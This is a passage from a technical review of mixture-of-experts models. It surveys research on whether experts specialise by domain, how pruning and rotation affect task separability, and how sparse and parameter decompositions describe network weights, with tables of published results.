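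Batches like the second one are common, because large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and each part may contain only a few texts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, found that most open-source training software computed the loss separately on each part. When they trained models this way, the models used experts about equally often on code, maths and literature. When they computed the loss over much larger and more varied batches, many experts processed more than 20% of the maths tokens, whereas none had exceeded 15% before. The models also improved, and one with 15 billion parameters went from 48.1% to 54.3% on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

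The variety of the text mattered more than the amount. In a smaller model, computing the balance from a few tokens drawn at random from the whole batch worked nearly as well as using every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) similarly reports that experts specialised more by domain in a model trained without a requirement to balance their use within each text.

### What experts respond to

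The Mixtral model has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. Its experts showed little sign of specialising by topic. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) found in *Mixtral of Experts* that the router distributed tokens among the experts in nearly the same way for physics and maths papers, medical abstracts and philosophy papers. The clearest patterns were in syntax. For example, the router always sent the indentation in program code to the same experts.

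Newer models have many more experts, and researchers describe their roles differently. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model label hundreds of experts based on the text where each expert contributed most to the output. They conclude that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), rather than covering whole domains.

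*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that an expert covers many unrelated narrow topics. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, a smaller model, compared with about 16.6 expected for features picked at random. Lasy and colleagues compare this with superposition, because unrelated topics seldom appear together and so can share an expert with little interference.

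They predict that an expert specialising in one domain would correspond to a single group, which seems too strict. With 50 groups, a field as broad as medicine could easily span several. The result is stronger evidence against experts with one narrow topic than against experts with a loose theme.

There is also no strong reason to expect a router to group inputs by human categories. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that we should expect this only if training includes an explicit objective for it.

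### Whether neurons inside experts are less polysemantic

An expert can be hard to label even if its neurons are easy to interpret, so Herbst and colleagues also tested the neurons. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of program code, from the activations of only k neurons. If a classifier does well with k = 1, one neuron tracks the concept by itself.

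Classifiers often came close to their best performance with a single neuron from an expert, while those for dense models did much worse with one neuron than with many. OLMoE, which uses one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so a larger total parameter count doesn't explain the difference. Models that use a smaller share of their experts per token also did better. Qwen3-30B, which uses a sixteenth, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses a quarter. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports the same advantage over dense models for concepts related to personalisation.

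The comparison favours experts because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. Those tokens were already partly sorted, whereas a neuron in a dense model has to distinguish a concept from every other kind of text. They also reported only the best expert in the best layer for each concept. Finding one clear neuron for "closing bracket" does not show that most neurons in that expert are clear.

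*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes 100 toy models with ten experts each. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 did not represent any feature separately from other features, and 387 represented just one separately.

### Whether different tasks use different experts

Different tasks often depend most on different experts, but the full sets of experts they depend on overlap. Dong and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts by their total router weight on maths, coding and science problems. The top 16 in each layer were largely different for the three fields. The top 128 overlapped more, but that is half the experts in a layer, and two random halves would share half their members on average. The fields shared more experts in early layers than in later ones.

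The researchers then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for only one field:

| Experts removed | Maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| Maths only | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Science only | 79.3% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Coding only | 78.7% | 71.7% | 55.7% |

Each removal lowered the model's score by 8 to 12 points in its own field and by at most about 2 points in the others. (The paper gives the loss in coding as 6.64 points, but the scores it reports differ by 7.64.) Few of the neuron deletions in dense models were this selective. However, the model kept at least 83% of its original score in each field, so removing a field's experts weakens the skill without eliminating it.

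*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite. In three models, including Qwen3-30B, the top experts were nearly the same for nine groups of MMLU subjects. When two groups' lists of top experts were compared, on average about 87% of the experts on either list were on both. If two lists of eight experts had seven in common, the figure would be 7/9, or 78%.

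This may reflect the form of exam questions more than their subjects. The researchers generally recorded the router's weights only at the last token, where the model is about to choose an answer, whatever the subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that the form of a task matters. The most important neurons for multiple-choice and open-ended tasks on the same kind of content overlapped by an average of 35% across six models, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples of the same form.

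Their main result is about the neurons inside experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and took the top 6.25% in each layer for each kind of text, such as medicine, maths or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, where chance would give about 6%.

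The neurons that mattered for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. For each kind of text, on average 13% to 23% of experts held an unusually large share of these neurons, and together those experts contained between two thirds and five sixths of them. But the same experts also held neurons for other kinds of text, so deleting an expert to remove medical knowledge would usually remove something else too.

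Some experts seem to be essential for every kind of input. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few experts that are the same whether the input is Chinese, maths or code. Without them, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1 produced repetitive text and lost their ability to reason.

### How many experts can go

REAP, the pruning method of Lasby and colleagues, runs calibration text through the model and gives expert j the score

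S_j = average of g_j(x) × ‖f_j(x)‖, over the tokens that expert j processes

where g_j(x) is the router's weight and ‖f_j(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. It then deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. Suppose expert A processes 1,000 tokens with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 2, and expert B processes ten tokens with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 4. A scores 0.2 and B scores 2, so REAP deletes A first, although A contributes ten times as much in total. The aim is to protect specialists that are rarely active. EASY-EP, the method of Dong and colleagues, adds up contributions instead of averaging them, and gives more weight to tokens that the experts change a lot.

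These are REAP's results for two models, without any finetuning:

| Model | Experts removed | Code | Maths | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | None | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 55.1 | 88.8 | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 58.0 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25% | 58.5 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 67.4 |
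| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | 51.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 55.4 |

The results for code, maths and writing show task-specific compression, because the calibration text was of the same kind as the task. When the calibration used general web text instead, accuracy on code collapsed, in some cases to zero.

When Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B by averaging similar ones, its code score fell to 39.7 or 36.4, depending on the merging method. Deleting half the experts with REAP left the score at 54.1. The deleted experts were therefore not simply duplicates of the ones that stayed, because merging duplicates would have done little harm.

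DeepSeek-R1 also needed only half its experts for one field at a time. Pruned with EASY-EP, using 25 calibration examples per field, it averaged 66.6 on eight tests, compared with 67.2 for the full model. With a quarter of its experts it averaged 45.2. The version pruned for maths scored 46.1% on coding instead of 63.3%, and 46.4% on medical exam questions instead of 92.7%. Removing all the experts that maths didn't need seriously damaged performance in other fields, whereas removing the experts specific to maths had barely affected it.

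Experts are less divided by language when the task is the same. According to *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), calibrating on different languages led to the removal of many of the same experts. A model pruned for translation between English and four languages also lost little quality on three others not used in calibration. This overlap helps an engineer build a small translator, but not remove a single language.

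Fewer experts can be removed from a model meant for general use. One half-size DeepSeek-R1 for all the fields together averaged 61.5. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), which covers commercial tasks in several languages, recommends removing no more than 25% of experts from models that write text. At 50%, pruning with REAP lowered scores by 22 points on one writing task and 25 on another. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) points out that an expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero and is removed first, so a skill missing from the calibration text is at particular risk.

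It is hard to predict which skills a given calibration text will protect. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives scores for Qwen3.6-35B after REAP removed 30% of its experts. HumanEval and MBPP both test how well a model writes short Python programs.

| Calibration text | HumanEval | MBPP | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 28.1% | 52.4% | 29.7% |
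| Code | 66.5% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Maths | 72.0% | 26.4% | 56.0% |
| Official mixture | 71.3% | 14.8% | 53.9% |

Calibrating on maths preserved the HumanEval score better than calibrating on code did, but it halved the MBPP score. If programming depended on one set of experts, the two scores should have changed together. Part of the loss may come from the model failing to answer in the expected format, as in other pruned models.

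Since each expert mixes several functions, pruning neurons inside the experts might work better than removing whole experts. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons across all experts in six models, which kept 91% to 98% of their performance. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 71.9 across 11 tests when pruned with the better of their two scoring rules, compared with 69.0 when pruned with REAP and 74.7 for the full model. But when they removed half the expert neurons from Qwen3-30B, it scored 52.7, compared with 60.8 with REAP.

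### Training experts to specialise by domain

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training instead of the pruning. They trained two models with the same design on the same trillion tokens. Each has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. In the standard model, any token can use any expert. In EMO, all the tokens in a document must use experts from one pool, which contains the experts with the highest average router weight over that document. The pool's size varies randomly between documents. Training uses no topic labels, and the load-balancing loss is computed over many documents at once so that it doesn't conflict with restricting each document to a pool.

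They then kept only the experts most used in a given subject, such as physics or history, and tested each model on that subject. With a quarter of the experts, the standard model lost more than 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With an eighth, the standard model lost about 15 points and EMO lost about 3.

The same change made the routing easier to interpret. The researchers grouped tokens by which experts the router favoured. The groups in the standard model were word types, such as prepositions and proper names, while those in EMO were subjects, such as health, news reporting and US politics.

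Specialisation slightly lowered most scores. The full EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard model on four of five sets of tests, and 0.4 points higher on the fifth.

This is a much better test of whether separation helps pruning than the earlier attempts with image models, because the two networks differ only in how they were trained. But EMO was trained with restricted pools of experts, the same condition in which it was tested, and that could also explain the result. Such training does seem to matter, because models trained with a single pool size did poorly with other sizes. Wang, Bhagia and Min also suggest switching off the experts for unwanted material, such as gambling or adult content, but they tested how well EMO keeps one subject, not whether it can lose one and keep the rest.

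## Finding separable parts in a different set of units

Looking for tasks in neurons, attention heads or experts assumes that a network separates its tasks into the components its designers defined. This assumption may not hold. In the rotated four-block layer, the four tasks were separate, but deleting neurons would have harmed all of them.

### Two tasks that share both neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and serves two tasks, French and arithmetic. Neuron 1 outputs f + a and neuron 2 outputs f − a, where f is the strength of the French signal and a is the strength of the arithmetic signal.

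| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only (f = 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Arithmetic only (a = 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both (f = 3, a = 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both tasks, but on a graph with one neuron on each axis, French inputs lie along one diagonal and arithmetic inputs along the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each task its own axis. The layer has as many neurons as features, so this isn't superposition.

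If an engineer deletes neuron 2, an output of 2 from neuron 1 could mean French or arithmetic, so both tasks suffer. The engineer can instead set half the difference between the two neurons' outputs to zero, which makes both neurons output f. This removes arithmetic and leaves French intact. The layer still has two neurons, but they are now duplicates and can be merged. The engineer can therefore shrink the layer, but only after finding the right directions and rewriting the weights.

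A ReLU makes the rewriting harder. If f is 1 and a is 3, the neurons' totals are 4 and −2, and the ReLU turns them into 4 and 0. Half the sum and half the difference were 1 and 3 before the ReLU, but both are 2 after it. A rewritten layer with one neuron for f and one for a would still output 1 and 3, so it would compute a different function from the original layer.

### Rotating before pruning

Ning and Rangaraju (2025), in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, explain when an engineer can rotate a layer at no cost. Let R be a rotation, Rᵀ its reverse and φ the activation function. Rotating and then reversing the rotation changes nothing, so

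φ(Wx) = φ(RᵀRWx)

The engineer can absorb the rotation R into the layer's weights, W. If the activation function φ gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it, the engineer can also absorb Rᵀ into the next layer's weights, so the rotation adds no parameters. ReLU lacks this property, so Rᵀ remains as an additional matrix.

Ning and Rangaraju replaced ReLU with a function that splits a layer's activations into two groups and rescales each group according to the overall sizes of both. They then rotated the axes within each group to concentrate activity in as few directions as possible, and deleted the weakest directions. In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, this let them reliably prune about 70% of the parameters without finetuning, up from about 30%. Even before pruning, the redesigned network was about 4.5% less accurate than one with ReLU.

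The gain probably overstates what rotation could do for an ordinary network. With the new activation function, nothing in training favours the neurons' own axes over any others in the same group, so there was little reason for important features to line up with neurons. The rotation also sorts directions by how active they are, regardless of task, which suits general compression better than removing one skill.

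Transformers allow some rotations without such a redesign, though Ning and Rangaraju note that earlier methods still had to add some parameters. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) shows how rotations change the scores that magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT use. Suppose a neuron has two incoming weights, both 3, so neither is an obvious one to delete. Rotating its inputs by 45 degrees changes the weights to 4.24 and 0, and the second can be deleted. All the neurons in a layer share the same rotation, so it rarely makes their weights this easy to delete.

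Rotation can also help directly with interpretability. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses only a model's activations to learn a rotation that splits them into groups of directions that are as independent as possible. This method could find the two diagonals in the example if the French and arithmetic signals varied independently. It would fail if both signals followed bell curves of the same width, for the reason Locatello and colleagues gave.

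### Where neurons are good units

An activation function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which also encourages features to line up with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B. Each MLP in the model computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them into the stream connecting the layers. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had usually treated the values after this mixing as the "neurons", but no activation function acts on those values individually, so their axes have no special role.

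Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked units by estimated importance, kept the top ones, set the rest to their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. Circuits made of neurons before the mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers after it. With a better way to estimate importance, keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and removing those 200 eliminated nearly all of it. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and tests on two Gemma models supported the result.

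They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, turning down a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

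This is good evidence that rotation is less of a problem inside MLPs than the two-neuron example might suggest. It also suggests that some of the apparent tangling in dense models comes from where researchers look and how they rank units. But a small circuit for one task doesn't make tasks separable, since the same 200 neurons could serve many other tasks. A small circuit may also still be complex. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb.

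### Splitting a matrix into sparse parts

Another approach is to find new units in the weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues replace a trained weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each new unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with ten inputs and ten outputs has 20 connections but can account for 100 entries of W.

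To find A and B, the method runs sample text through the model, records the inputs h that reach the matrix, and minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

while limiting the number of nonzero entries in A and B together. The technique comes from compression research, and here the same step makes the matrix smaller and produces units to study.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in each of five models: GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. They compared their units with those of transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP. For a fair comparison, they generally required the losses of the models with replaced matrices to differ by at most 0.001 before extracting circuits. At matched loss, their circuits needed substantially fewer connections than the transcoders' circuits on all four GPT-2 tasks, which included choosing a pronoun and completing a range of years, and on all three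 tasks used for the Qwen models.

On the task with years, a sparser version in GPT-2 needed 12,303 connections and the transcoder needed 184,320, though the sparser version's loss was about 0.008 higher. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, so the transcoder's circuit contains 48 features. The new units average 768 connections, so the smaller circuit contains about 16 units if they are typical. In that case, the 15-fold difference would come from having a fifth as many connections per unit and a third as many units.

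The sparse connections mattered more than the change of units. Yan and colleagues also split the matrix exactly into dense factors, once with a standard decomposition and once with random rotations. The resulting circuits needed more connections, though on some tasks they used no more units. The sparse method's advantage over transcoders was less consistent when the researchers replaced a whole MLP, which is what transcoders normally do, and transcoders did about as well in several of those comparisons.

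The factorised matrices have half as many nonzero weights as the originals in the main version and a quarter as many in the sparser one, not counting the data that records their positions. Factorising all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small left 26.8 million nonzero weights out of about 85 million. The loss was 3.90, and finetuning the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed 140 times as much text.

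That comparison does not test weight-sparse training at its best, because the model trained from scratch was no wider than GPT-2 and kept about a third of its weights. Gao and colleagues used wide models and kept as few as one in 1,000 weights.

The new units' readability is less certain than their compactness. Yan and colleagues checked the meanings of six units from the circuit for completing years. Four responded to numbers or measurements in unrelated text, one to punctuation and one to the names of species. The researchers acknowledge that a different starting point, sample of text or level of sparsity could produce different units. Compact circuits therefore do not establish that the method has found the network's own divisions.

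### Short descriptions and readable ones

A sparse autoencoder also replaces a layer's neurons with other units, but usually with many more of them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, ask whether the result is still a shorter description. They imagine sending a friend a layer's activations, encoded as features, together with the dictionary needed to decode them. For each token, the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

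L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where L₀ is the number of active features, D the size of the dictionary and B the number of bits for each feature's strength. One autoencoder for GPT-2 uses 65 of 25,000 features per token. With 7 bits for each strength, its description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376.

The saving doesn't count the dictionary, which the sender transmits only once. The dictionary has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, about four times the number of weights in one of GPT-2's MLPs. At 7 bits per number, the total saving would match the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. That is a small number for a computer that processes billions of tokens, and Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary's size as negligible over large amounts of data. But a person still has to learn 25,000 features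 instead of 768 neurons. The autoencoder's description also captures only 93% of the variation in the activations.

Making features sparser does not always shorten the description. A dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature was active for any text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give this dictionary a description length of 13,993 bits per token, but they got that figure by multiplying the two bracketed terms in their formula instead of adding them. The formula actually gives about 2,006 bits, which is longer than the ordinary autoencoder's description but shorter than the raw activations. The stronger objection to this dictionary is its size, because with a separate entry for every text it would explain nothing that the texts have in common.

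Description length also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose snouts and fur each appear in 10% of pictures. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or three features: snout alone, fur alone, and both together. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, but its description can be longer:

| How often both appear | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
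|---|---|---|
| 1% of pictures (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of pictures (nearly always together) | 0.94 | 0.60 |

By this standard, a combined feature is worth having only if the combination occurs often enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that rebuilt the images equally well. The shortest descriptions used features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders learned something close to whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

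They also require that people can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together, because shorter is not always more readable. A compressed computer file, for example, is short but unreadable because nobody can interpret one part of it without the rest.

### Dividing the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the same standard to a network's weights. They write that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long and full of polysemantic parts. They look instead for components that add up to the original weights, are each as simple as possible, and are needed as rarely as possible.

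In the two-neuron layer, neuron 1 has weights of 1 and 1 on f and a, and neuron 2 has weights of 1 and −1. This weight matrix could be split into two components, one containing both neurons' weights on f and the other containing both neurons' weights on a. Removing the second component removes arithmetic from both neurons. Braun and colleagues recovered known components like these in three small artificial networks, including Elhage and colleagues' toy model. In that model, each component corresponded to one feature, even though the features shared neurons.

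The method required too much compute and was too fragile to use on language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical by training a second network to predict how important each component is for a given input. The revised method then weakens the unimportant components by random amounts to check that the output stays the same.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary that looks for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant components. This can expose components that cancel each other out, as can the test proposed in reply to Drori's study of sparse circuits.

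They decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available components, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The next table shows how well the model predicted text with different components switched on, and how much of its original training it had taken to reach that level.

| Components switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
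|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important components therefore loses much of what the model learned late in training. The components were also vulnerable to adversarial search, which changed the model's predictions moderately after 20 steps and about 30 times as much after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

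Encouragingly, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold. Transcoder features, by contrast, kept splitting as the dictionary grew. The stable count suggests that the number of components in use depends more on the model than on the researcher's settings.

The decomposition is short for each token but not as a whole. Each component of an attention matrix takes 1,536 numbers and each component of an MLP matrix takes 3,840, so the 10,000 components in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the matrices they describe. At a single token, the 205 important components contain at most 2.8% as many numbers as those matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues add that they want a short description of the computation, and that even a short list of weights is only a stand-in for one.

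In a May 2026 post, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later tests on larger models were less favourable. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix from each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four passages that activated a component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. On components from Gemma, the language model was right 20% of the time for Bushnaq and colleagues' method, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time for Cao and colleagues' own method.

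Their method ties each component to a feature of the model's activations, so that the component switches on when the feature does. It also trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues judge them mainly by the model's final predictions. Adding this local target to the earlier method improved it, but not enough to match the new one. Yan and colleagues had similar difficulty with the earlier method on one matrix in GPT-2. Both groups were promoting alternatives, and neither repeated the original test of decomposing a whole model at once. Still, their results cast doubt on whether the earlier method is ready for larger models.

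Cao and colleagues' components give a readable description of a weight matrix, but the description is much larger than the matrix itself. For GPT-2, they used 24,576 components to describe a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights. The components contain 94 million numbers, 40 times as many as the matrix. On average, only 32 components are active per token, which makes each step easier to follow.

Storing only the components that a task needs could compress the matrix for that task. Each component takes 3,840 numbers to store, so this saves space only if the task needs fewer than about 614 components, or 2.5% of the total. Different tokens use different components, so a task as broad as French could easily exceed that limit. Adding the French components together would produce a matrix of the original size, which would remove arithmetic without saving any weights.
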